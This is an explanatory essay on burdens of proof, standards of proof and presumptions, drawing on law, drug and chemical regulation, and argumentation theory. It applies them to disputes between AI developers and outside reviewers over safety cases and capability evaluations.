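# Burden of proof in AI debate, safety cases and capability evaluations

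## What is a burden of proof, and which parts of it can be assigned?

A burden of proof determines who must supply evidence in a dispute, how much evidence is enough, and who loses if the matter is still unresolved when a decision is due. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, because a court has to give a verdict even when the judge cannot tell what happened. It also applies to other disputes that must end in a decision, including many that arise when advanced AI systems are evaluated. For example, a company may say that its new model is safe to release while an outsider says that it may not be, and each can insist that the other provide the proof.

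Before Anthropic released its AI model Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it tested whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team needs to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not. An outside report, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), judged this conclusion probably right but the evidence for it thin. Most of the case rested on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do. Anthropic had also disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

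Suppose instead that the reviewers doubt the conclusion itself, and say so before the release rather than after it. They will have little time to argue. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the outside testers got access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, and the model went public on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That left four days to settle anything the final report raised. If the developer still says on the release date that the model cannot help make a weapon, and the reviewer still doubts it, somebody has to decide. That decision-maker, whether a regulator or a committee inside the company, is the judge. The developer is the proponent, the party defending a claim, and the reviewer is the critic, the party challenging it.

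### Who must bring evidence, and who loses without it

The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the judge to consider a point. A developer who brings no test results fails it, and the judge can refuse the release without weighing anything. A reviewer who offers only a hunch may fail it too, if the rules put such a burden on challenges. The threshold is low. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) collects the phrases that lawyers use for it, which range from a "scintilla of evidence" to enough evidence that reasonable people could disagree. Once a party has met the threshold, this burden no longer applies.

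The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, and whoever bears it loses if the judge remains undecided. In their lecture slides *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, Prakken and Sartor (2018) express this as the question of who loses on a point in the end if the evidence is balanced. Given the same evidence, an undecided judge refuses the release of a model if the developer bears this burden and allows it if the reviewer does. When the developer bears the burden, a refusal means only that nobody has convinced the judge that the model is safe, not that the judge thinks it is dangerous.

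One party can bear the burden of production on a point while the other bears the burden of persuasion. In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence of a killing and of intent and persuade the jury of both, but it does not have to anticipate every possible defence. An accused who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who says the victim had a knife. The prosecution must then persuade the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the accused did not act in self-defence.

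Contract law handles excuses differently. A plaintiff who claims that a contract exists must prove an offer and an acceptance. The defendant can contest the acceptance just by raising doubt about it. But if she replies that she was insane when she accepted, she must produce evidence of insanity and persuade the court of it, and she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Burdens therefore attach to individual propositions, and the same person can be the critic of one and the proponent of another.

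Suppose our reviewer says the testers gave the model too little computing time. The rules could follow the murder trial, so that the reviewer produces some evidence of this and the developer then has to persuade the judge that the time was sufficient. Or they could follow the contract case, so that the reviewer has to persuade the judge that it was insufficient. If the judge cannot tell, the developer loses the point under the murder rule and wins it under the contract rule. A procedure that merely puts "the burden of proof" on the developer does not specify which rule applies, and many real disputes will depend on secondary points like this one.

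A presumption is a conclusion that the judge accepts without proof until someone rebuts it. For example, a regulator might presume that a model is safe if it is no more capable than one already on the market. A developer who shows this would not have to show anything else unless a critic brings evidence against the presumption. According to Prakken and Sartor, judges in Dutch and Italian civil procedure must also accept a factual claim that the other side does not contest, even if nobody has offered evidence for it.

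The default outcome is what happens if the question is still unsettled when time runs out. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012), an economic analysis of how strong evidence should have to be, gives two opposite defaults. A new driver may not drive until someone grants permission, while a person stays out of a psychiatric hospital until someone orders a commitment. An AI model has more than two possible defaults. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not established that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons, but it could not confidently rule this out either. It released the model with additional protections, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes as a precautionary choice. Under another rule, the same doubt might have led to a ban or an unrestricted release.

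The default outcome often follows from the burden of persuasion, but not always. The burden of persuasion governs a decision that a judge makes after hearing the evidence, and a deadline can pass before any judge has decided. For example, a company's rules may require its safety team to demonstrate that a model is safe, while the company still releases the model on the announced day unless somebody intervenes. The critic then bears the risk of an unfinished argument, despite the rule.

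### The burden that nobody assigns

Another burden, the tactical burden, is the practical need to reply because one is currently losing. No rule assigns it. It falls on whoever would probably lose if the argument stopped at that moment.

Prakken and Sartor trace the tactical burden through their murder case. The prosecution proves the killing and the intent, so the accused has to respond or risk conviction. The accused produces the witness who saw a knife, which shifts the tactical burden to the prosecution. The prosecution finds a witness who says that the accused had time to run away, which shifts it back. The accused then shows that this witness is a friend of the victim, and the prosecution has to respond again or risk an acquittal. The burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution throughout, and the accused meets the burden of production on self-defence once, with the witness who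 saw the knife. When people say in the middle of an argument that "the burden of proof has shifted", they nearly always mean the tactical burden.

The designer of a procedure can assign the burdens of production and persuasion, set the standard of proof and any presumptions, and choose the default outcome. The tactical burden depends on the arguments made so far and on the parties' guesses about how the judge will assess them. A designer can affect it only indirectly, mostly through the burden of persuasion, because the party with that burden has to remove doubts while the opponent only has to raise them. Raising a doubt usually takes less work than removing one, which makes flooding possible, where one side raises more challenges or makes more claims than the other can deal with before the deadline.

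### How much proof is enough

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet a burden of persuasion. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more probable than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which some theorists read as a probability of guilt above 90% or 95%. Such a number can be derived from how much harm a wrong decision would do, so it need not be arbitrary.

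Let p be the judge's probability, after hearing the evidence, that the model is dangerous. The judge can make two mistakes. Wrongly approving a dangerous model costs A, and wrongly blocking a safe one costs B. Assume for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Approval then has an expected cost of p × A, because it is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. The judge should approve only if approval is the cheaper of the two:

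p × A < (1 − p) × B

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (A + B) < B, and so

p < B / (B + A)

Suppose that wrongly approving a model is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking it, so A = 99 and B = 1. The judge should approve only if the probability of danger is below the threshold of 1/100, so the developer must leave the judge more than 99% sure that the model is safe. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, the civil standard.

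The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the criminal standard the same way. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%, so even an 89% suspicion is not enough. In the weapons example, a 1% suspicion is enough to stop the model because failing to stop a dangerous model is worse than stopping a safe one.

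The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Kaplow uses this to rebut the common argument that criminal cases need a strict standard because so much is at stake. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, and multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. Likewise, enormous stakes in AI justify a strict standard only if someone shows that one error would be much worse than the other, which a developer can dispute. If the blocked model would have sped up medical research, for example, B might be 11 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold to 10%. Nobody has measured A or B for a frontier model, and the formula can't supply their values, but parties who use it have to say which of the two costs they disagree about.

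The simple version leaves out the benefits of deciding correctly, but redefining A and B can account for them. Kaplow observes that, for each type of act, only the difference between permitting it and prohibiting it matters. So A becomes the harm a dangerous model would do minus any good it would also have done, and B becomes the good society loses when a safe model is not released. Medicine has a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor assigns a value to each of the four combinations of treatment and disease and treats only when the probability of disease exceeds the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value.

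The formula suits the approval of a model better than a trial. A verdict about a past act also affects what other people do later, because it deters some harmful behaviour and some harmless behaviour. Kaplow argues that these effects should largely determine the standard of proof at trial. A licensing decision mainly determines whether a particular activity goes ahead. Releasing a model is closer to licensing, although developers learn from each decision what sort of evidence gets a model approved.

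With a threshold of 1%, the amount of evidence the developer must provide depends on how likely the judge initially thinks it is that the model is dangerous. If the judge starts at 10%, the odds of danger are 1 to 9, and the developer must lower them to below 1 to 99. The evidence must therefore be more than 11 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the judge starts at 50%, it must be more than 99 times as likely.

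If the judge's probabilities are accurate, the 1% rule means that, on average, fewer than one in a hundred approved models will be dangerous, but as many as 99 in a hundred blocked models could be safe. The actual share depends on how suspicious the blocked models looked. The encyclopedia makes the corresponding point about a 90% standard for conviction. Anyone who supports the 1% rule because they believe that A is 99 times B should be ready to accept that most blocked models could be safe.

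For a judge who has arrived at a probability, "the developer must prove safety to more than 99%" and "the critic must prove at least a 1% chance of danger" are the same rule. Naming the party that bears the burden of persuasion, without setting a standard, therefore gives the judge little guidance. The assignment matters when the judge has too little evidence to arrive at any probability. Kaplow can treat the default as immaterial in his licensing model, where ties go to prohibition, because his tribunal always has evidence of some strength to compare with the threshold. A judge who must decide by a release date may instead have only half a test report and an unanswered objection.

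### Three procedures for checking AI

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, picks the winner. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find the right answer alone can recognise it once an opponent has had the chance to expose the flaws in the wrong one.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about misalignment (roughly, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. The claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed rests on four further claims. A critic can attack any claim in such an argument, or the step from one claim to the next.

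A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Some evaluations use difficult questions that experts have also answered. In others, people attempt a task with and without the model's help. For example, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to participants who had the Claude 4 models.

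Each of these procedures distributes burdens, sometimes without anyone having chosen the distribution. Five questions bring it into the open:

1. Who must speak first? This is the party that has to produce evidence before anyone else need answer.
2. What must a challenge contain? It may be enough to say "I doubt it", or the critic may have to name a specific flaw and bring evidence for it.
3. How much proof is enough? Any answer implies a view about A and B, even if nobody has written the numbers down.
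4. When is a point closed? If either side can always reopen it, the tactical burden can go back and forth until the deadline.
5. Who loses if time runs out? Here the launch calendar may be a better guide than the written rules.

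## How do courts and regulators decide who must prove what?

Lawyers commonly give four reasons for putting a burden on one party. Whoever wants to change the existing state of affairs should justify the change. Whoever holds the evidence should produce it. If wrongly ruling for one party would do more harm than wrongly ruling for the other, the first party should have to convince the judge. And if one answer is usually right, the party arguing for a different answer should have to prove it.

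These reasons are easy to apply in a simple debt case. A lender who sues wants the court to take somebody's money, so the lender must prove the loan. If the borrower replies that she has repaid it, she must usually prove the payment, since she is the one who would have a receipt.

In harder cases the reasons conflict, as when a regulator wants to ban asbestos brake linings that a company has sold for decades. The regulator is seeking the change, which is a reason for it to bear the burden. But the company knows more about what goes into the linings and who handles them, and lung cancer is worse than more expensive brakes, which are reasons for the company to bear it. Likelihood could support either side, because most products on sale are safe enough, but these contain asbestos and most don't.

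People can disagree even about who is seeking the change. A developer who releases a new AI model changes what the public can do, but a regulator who blocks the release changes what developers have been free to do. Someone must first choose which situation counts as the status quo, and that choice often determines who bears the burden of proof.

The threshold formula already accounts for two of the four reasons: the harm from each mistake and the likelihood of each answer. It leaves out who holds the evidence, because that affects what the judge sees rather than how to weigh it. Holding more of the evidence is a good reason to make a party produce it, but doesn't show that the party should also lose when the judge is undecided. US employment discrimination law treats these as separate questions.

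### Three steps in a discrimination case

An employer knows why it dismissed someone, while the employee often has to guess. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) with a three-step procedure. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), Justice Lewis Powell explained for the Court that the burden of producing evidence shifts to the employer during those steps, but the burden of proving intentional discrimination stays with the employee.

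Joyce Burdine worked on a job-training programme run by a Texas state agency. She applied to become the programme's director, and the post stayed vacant for months. The head of the agency then hired a man from another division, dismissed Burdine and two colleagues, and kept one man as the programme's only other professional employee. Burdine sued for sex discrimination.

At the first step, the employee must show that she was qualified for an available position and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. She must prove this to the ordinary civil standard, but Powell called the burden "not onerous". If she does, the court presumes discrimination, because her evidence rules out the most common innocent explanations.

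At the second step, the employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason. The head of the agency testified that the three people he dismissed did not work well together. The agency did not have to convince the judge that this was his real reason, but it needed evidence, not just a lawyer's assertion. The reason also had to be clear enough for Burdine to challenge.

At the third step, the employee must persuade the court that the employer discriminated. She can do so directly or by showing that the employer's explanation is not believable. If the judge is still undecided, the employee loses.

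The appeals court in Burdine's case had demanded more of the employer, requiring the agency to prove its reasons and to prove that the man it kept was better qualified. Otherwise, the court reasoned, an employer could invent a lawful reason. Powell replied that an invented reason would have to be specific, that employers have an incentive to support their explanations anyway, and that the employee can demand documents and consult the government's files on her complaint. Access to documents is the best answer because it directly addresses the employee's lack of evidence. The argument from incentives is weaker because an employer who leaves the judge undecided still wins.

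A false explanation can meet a burden of production, so the fear of invented reasons was justified. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons for demoting and dismissing a Black correctional officer, but was not convinced that race was the real reason. The U.S. Supreme Court held that disbelief of the employer's reasons did not automatically entitle the officer to win. The burden of production still gives the other side an explanation to test.

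The three steps are still in use, though some judges want to abandon them. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the burden of persuasion remains with the employee "at all times". Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately that the steps have no basis in the statute. Thomas also objected that lower courts use them to decide whether a case should go to trial, when an employee at that stage only needs to show a genuine dispute, not prove anything. The Court declined a challenge to the steps in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). Within months, another employee asked the Court to overrule them, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2 The McDonnell Douglas Doctrine*.

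### How much does it take to defeat a presumption?

In Burdine's case, one witness's testimony was enough to end the presumption of discrimination. American scholars of evidence have long disagreed about whether presumptions should end so easily.

James Bradley Thayer, in *A Preliminary Treatise on Evidence at the Common Law* (1898), treated a presumption as a rule about who must produce evidence next. The presumption disappears once the opponent has produced enough evidence, so lawyers later nicknamed this the "bursting bubble" theory. Edmund Morgan, a Harvard law professor who wrote on the subject from the 1930s, thought it gave presumptions too little force, because a witness whom the judge only half believed could cancel a presumption that the law had good reason to make. He thought the opponent should have to persuade the judge that the presumed fact is false.

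Suppose a sender proves that she posted a letter, and the law presumes that it arrived. The addressee testifies that it never came, and the judge cannot decide whom to believe. The sender loses under Thayer's rule and the addressee loses under Morgan's. Thayer's rule still allows the judge to reason that most letters arrive, but it no longer requires a finding that this one did. Powell makes the same point about Burdine's evidence, which the court could still weigh after the presumption was gone.

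In most civil cases, the US Federal Rules of Evidence follow Thayer, so a presumption shifts only the burden of production. In California, a presumption that exists only to make trials run more smoothly shifts the burden of production, while one that serves a wider public policy, such as the presumption that a marriage is valid, shifts the burden of persuasion. California's approach seems sensible because it ties a presumption's strength to the reason for having it.

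The choice between Thayer's and Morgan's rules would matter to a regulator who presumes that an AI model is safe if it is no more capable than one already on the market. Under Thayer's rule, a reviewer with one credible contrary test result could return the burden of proving safety to the developer, which favors a critic who wants delay. Under Morgan's, the reviewer would have to convince the regulator that the model is dangerous, which favors a developer who obtained the presumption through a flattering comparison.

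### The devil's proof

Medieval jurists used the term *probatio diabolica*, the devil's proof, for a demand that no ordinary litigant could meet. Their standard example was ownership. To prove that you own a field, you must prove that the seller owned it, that the seller before them owned it, and so on back to the first owner.

Lawyers now also use the term for demands to prove a negative, such as that something never happened. Some negatives are easy to prove, such as that there is no elephant in a room, which anyone can check by looking. Others are hard because nobody can list everything that would have to be checked, as with the claim that no user, by any method, could get help with a weapon from a particular AI model.

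One remedy is to reverse the burden. The owner of a patent on a manufacturing process usually cannot inspect a competitor's factory to find out how it makes an identical product. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property therefore requires courts, in certain circumstances, to presume that the competitor used the patented process unless it proves otherwise. The reversal is fair because the competitor can prove a positive fact, namely which process it uses. Reversing the burden helps much less when neither side can point to such a fact.

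Another remedy is to give the party with the burden access to the other side's evidence, as US courts did for Burdine. The patent owner could likewise get an order to see the competitor's production records.

A legislator can also replace an impossible proof with an easier one. Under early Roman law, someone who acquired land in good faith and held it for two years became its owner, so they didn't need to trace earlier sales. Some true owners lost their land because they were slow to object, but the rule gave courts a question they could settle.

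### When the maker must prove safety

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the product for safety. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The Act required adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable", rather than an impossible proof (a "devil's proof") that the drug would never hurt anyone.

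The 1938 law moved the burden to the manufacturer but left the default outcome in its favour, because an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Thalidomide meanwhile caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. It also ended automatic approval, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

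All four reasons for placing a burden typically favour placing it on the manufacturer. The manufacturer wants to introduce something new and runs the trials. Approving a poisonous drug usually does more harm than delaying a good one, and most drug candidates fail.

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, adopted in 2006, splits the burden according to how worrying a substance is. Under the slogan "no data, no market", a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a chemical per year without registering it and supplying safety data. This requirement is largely a burden of production. The European Chemicals Agency first checks only that the file is complete, not whether the data are sound, and the company can normally start after three weeks if it hears nothing. If the authorities later want to restrict the chemical, they must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies bear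 the burden of persuasion only for substances on a special list, which includes some that cause cancer. To keep using one of these, a company must show either that it adequately controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

British workplace law goes further and puts a burden of persuasion on the accused in a criminal trial. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people so far as is "reasonably practicable". The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed someone to a risk. Under section 40, the employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so a jury that cannot decide this point must convict.

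Employers' better access to evidence favours putting the burden of proof on them here, but the usual view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one favours leaving it with the prosecution. In *R v Davies* (2002) the English Court of Appeal upheld section 40, partly because employers know what precautions they considered and why they rejected them. The employer has to prove a negative, but only about the measures available at a particular workplace.

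### The asbestos ban that failed

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did the opposite for chemicals already on sale. While sales continued, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", and it could use only the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection.

The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 the agency issued a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if later deaths counted for less, and cost roughly $450–800 million.

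In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos is toxic and said that courts presume an agency's rules to be valid, so a challenger must show otherwise. But the EPA still had to justify the ban, and because a ban was the harshest measure available, the agency bore the heaviest burden.

The EPA had compared a world with no further regulation to a world with no asbestos manufacturing. Smith held that it should have started with the mildest measure, such as warning labels, and worked up to stricter ones, estimating the costs and benefits of each. The ban could not stand if any milder measure would have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, so the EPA in effect had to prove a negative about every alternative in the statute. Unlike in a true devil's proof, the list was finite, but each alternative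 needed a separate analysis.

The EPA had tried to pass some of this work to the industry. Its rule covered some products that had no substitute yet, and the agency argued that companies could apply for a temporary waiver if none appeared. Smith replied that companies would have to convince the EPA that they deserved a waiver, and that the agency could not lighten its own burden of proof by shifting it to them.

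He was more lenient about the safety of substitutes, and did not require the EPA to find and test every replacement for asbestos. But the agency had to respond once a challenger brought credible evidence that a replacement was dangerous, and it had failed to do this for brakes. A study the EPA had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones.

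The EPA lost partly for reasons other than the burden of persuasion. After its hearings had closed, it introduced new exposure estimates that raised the expected number of deaths avoided from 120 to 168, so opponents had no chance to question them. Some parts of the ban were also extremely expensive. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43–76 million for each life saved. With more care, the EPA might have saved the ban on brakes, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit. The judge was "tempted to uphold" that part on the cost figures alone.

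Still, the ruling had a lasting effect. The EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the 1976 provisions, according to Rothschild (2024). Companies could keep selling a suspect chemical without winning the argument, because sales were allowed by default.

In 2016, Congress deleted the words "least burdensome" from the law and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. The agency must still consider costs and alternatives when it chooses what to do about the risk, and it must still support its rule with substantial evidence. Congress also required manufacturers of new chemicals to wait for an EPA finding before starting production, whereas previously they could start if the agency did nothing for 90 days. The EPA still bears the burden for chemicals already on sale.

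Two rulings from late 2026, both by the court that threw out the 1989 asbestos ban, show how much can still depend on who must prove what. In September the court struck down the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, after finding legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). In November it dismissed every challenge to a 2024 ban on the remaining uses of the most common type of asbestos. Judge Kurt Engelhardt held that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them, so none had standing (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*).

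*No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the industry associations spent one sentence of their brief on standing, and that the court refused to consider evidence that arrived after the hearing. The associations had also relied on the 1991 decision (*Asbestos Ban Under Fire*, 2025), but the court never reached that argument. The new asbestos ban survived because it was already in force and the challengers failed to meet a burden of their own, not because the EPA had proved its case.

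### The cost of waiting for proof

The main objection to making manufacturers prove safety is that good products arrive late or not at all. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half after the 1962 reform. He concluded that the reform had cost patients more than it saved them.

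Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries anyway. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet demand the same proof that drugs work. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell to about a third of its earlier level in Britain and about a sixth in the United States. If American research productivity would have fallen only as much as Britain's without the reform, the American rules cut it roughly in half, though the two countries also differed in other ways.

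A count of new drugs falls even if the drugs that disappear are useless. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 products that it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Part of the later decline in new drugs was therefore what Congress intended, but the review doesn't show how many effective drugs patients also lost.

The harm from slow decisions is better documented. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge manufacturers fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. These figures support the objection, since they imply that the earlier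 delays had led to many deaths. But manufacturers bore the same burden of persuasion before and after 1992, so at least some of the harm came from a shortage of reviewers and not from the burden.

The standard of proof can also vary with the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, much as the threshold formula does. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the paper calculates a best figure of more than 20%. The manufacturer would still have to prove that the drug works, but to a lower standard.

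The argument for a lower standard of proof is strongest when the same people bear the risk and stand to benefit. A patient with pancreatic cancer can reasonably try a drug that may not work. If an AI model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have used the model. A developer who wants a lower standard would therefore have to show that the benefits also justify the risk to people who don't use the model.

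## When does a challenge have to be answered?

A judge can tell a lawyer that an objection needs evidence or comes too late, but most arguments have no judge. Researchers in argumentation theory, which is about how people should argue, study what the two sides owe each other in these arguments, and in particular whether someone who makes a claim must respond every time another person doubts it.

The Roman jurist Paulus wrote that the burden of proof falls on the person who affirms, not the person who denies. People still appeal to this rule in everyday arguments, but it does little to settle who has the burden, because almost any denial is also an assertion. For example, a reviewer who denies that an AI model is safe is in effect asserting that it is dangerous.

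Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, placed the burden of proof on whoever challenges an established position. In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) he wrote that every existing institution has a presumption in its favour, because change is not good in itself. He did not mean that existing institutions are probably good. A court presumes a prisoner innocent without thinking he probably is, since if it thought so it would release him at once.

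Whately also warned that a speaker who has the presumption may lose by volunteering proofs instead of asking the other side for theirs. He compared such a speaker to troops who could hold a fortress against any attack but may lose if they march out to fight in the open. A developer whose model is already on sale could take this as advice to publish nothing.

### Can a proponent refuse a bare "why?"

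Small children discover that they can respond to any answer by asking "why?" again. Ancient sceptics built an argument on this. If every claim needs a reason, and every reason is a further claim, then a critic who just keeps asking can force the proponent to go on forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something unproved.

Michael Williams, in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), replies that the sceptic wins only by assuming that challenges need no justification. He holds that a claim stands by default until someone gives a specific reason to think that it is false, or that the speaker is in no position to know. The speaker doesn't have to answer a critic who has no such reason. Williams compares this to the presumption of innocence, which requires the accuser to make a case first.

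Robert Brandom had described the same "default and challenge" structure in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Some claims stand by default, such as "I have ten fingers" and "There have been black dogs". People can challenge even these, but the challenge also needs some justification.

Few listeners would accept "This model cannot help anyone build a weapon" without evidence, unlike "I have ten fingers", so a developer could not use the default-and-challenge view to avoid testing. The view is more useful for the hundreds of smaller claims that a test report depends on, such as the claim that the testers copied the scores correctly. If a reviewer could demand proof of each of these without giving a reason, testers would never finish a report.

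### What does the critic owe?

Theorists have written more about the duties of proponents than about those of critics, an imbalance that van Laar and Krabbe (2011) try to correct in *The burden of criticism*. In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus, and Wilma asks, "Are you sure?" With this pure challenge, Wilma asks Bruce to argue for his claim but gives no hint of what would satisfy her. She could instead have posed a bound challenge by asking whether arsenic might be replacing phosphorus. That wouldn't commit her to the existence of arsenic-based life, but it would show Bruce what he has to rule out.

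Bruce may want to ask Wilma for such a hint. Whether she must give one depends on whether the claim she doubts is a presumption. Van Laar and Krabbe use "presumption" for a claim that both sides agreed to start from, or one that people in that setting take for granted, as biologists do with the claim that life needs phosphorus.

| The proponent asks the critic to… | If the claim is not a presumption | If the claim is a presumption |
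| --- | --- | --- |
| explain the doubt | The critic may decline | The critic must answer |
| argue that the claim is false | The critic must answer only if she has called it false | The same |
| show that the challenge is appropriate | The proponent may not ask this | The critic must answer |

Van Laar and Krabbe say that a critic who stops accepting a presumption and won't explain why commits the "Fallacy of Thwarting". A critic who keeps asking "Are you sure?" about an ordinary claim breaks no rule, though they consider this a poor move because the discussion would go better if she gave her reasons. Their rule offers weaker protection against unexplained challenges than Williams does, and it covers only what the two sides have already settled, so it helps to settle things early. For example, if a developer and a reviewer agree before testing that a certain set of tests is adequate, a reviewer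 who later doubts the tests must say why and justify reopening the matter.

The philosopher Michael Rescorla, whom van Laar and Krabbe quote, requires a little less of the critic. In his view, someone who doubts that the speaker has a physical body must explain the doubt so that the two can look for common ground, but doesn't have to prove anything.

In a commentary on van Laar and Krabbe, Marcelo Dascal objected that a duty to help the proponent cannot apply to every kind of debate. When each side just wants to win, a critic who explains how to answer her challenge hurts her own chances. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about flooding, because a critic who wants delay has the least reason to volunteer hints and will explain her doubts only if the rules require it.

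### Is the expert biased?

Suppose a developer hires a virologist to test a new model, and she says that it would not help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The developer argues that this is probably true because she is an expert on viruses. Argumentation theorists call this pattern an argument from expert opinion. It is reasonable but can go wrong in familiar ways, so Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, list six critical questions for testing it. The questions are how credible the expert is, whether this is her field, what exactly she said, whether she is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether she has evidence.

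Now a reviewer asks, "Is the virologist biased?" The reviewer has no evidence that she is. There are two theories of what happens next.

On the first view, asking a critical question is enough to require an answer. Walton and Reed (2002), in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, write that the argument "defaults" as soon as the respondent asks one, and regains its weight only when the proponent answers successfully. Once the virologist's opinion is challenged, it carries no weight until the developer shows, for example, that she got a flat fee and owns no shares in the company. If the release decision is due that afternoon and the developer hasn't replied, the judge must disregard her opinion.

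On the second theory, the question has no effect until the reviewer backs it up with evidence, such as a public record showing that the virologist owns shares. If the decision is due that afternoon and the reviewer has found nothing, the virologist's opinion counts in full.

Each theory has an obvious weakness. Under the first, a reviewer facing ten experts can suspend the whole case by asking all six questions about each of them, which takes only sixty short sentences. Under the second, a reviewer with a well-founded suspicion may be unable to support it, because the reviewer doesn't know what the developer paid the virologist.

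Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, suggest a middle position. A critic can ask a question merely to probe, in which case the proponent has to answer but can do so briefly and without new evidence, for example "No, she got a flat fee." The critic then has to show that the answer is inadequate. The critic can also ask the question as an objection, implying that the virologist really is biased, but that is an assertion the critic has to support.

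This is close to the second and third steps in Joyce Burdine's discrimination case, where the employer had to give a reason and the employee then had to discredit it. It is better than either of the simpler theories, because the proponent can answer a bare question in one sentence and the critic still learns something. But it works only if the answer is specific enough for the critic to check, so "We are confident in her independence" should not count.

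Even so, each of the sixty questions needs an answer, and each answer may prompt another question. Godden and Walton ask when, if ever, a critic has to stop. They answer that questioning on a point ends when one side cannot meet its burden on that point, but the argument as a whole stays open until the dialogue closes. Their theory has no rule for who closes the dialogue or when.

### A different burden for each premise

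One need not choose a single theory for all six questions. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, present a mathematical model, also available as a computer program, that sorts the premises of an argument into three types:

- The proponent must support an **ordinary premise** from the start. In the virologist's case, these are that she is an expert on viruses and that she said what the developer reports.
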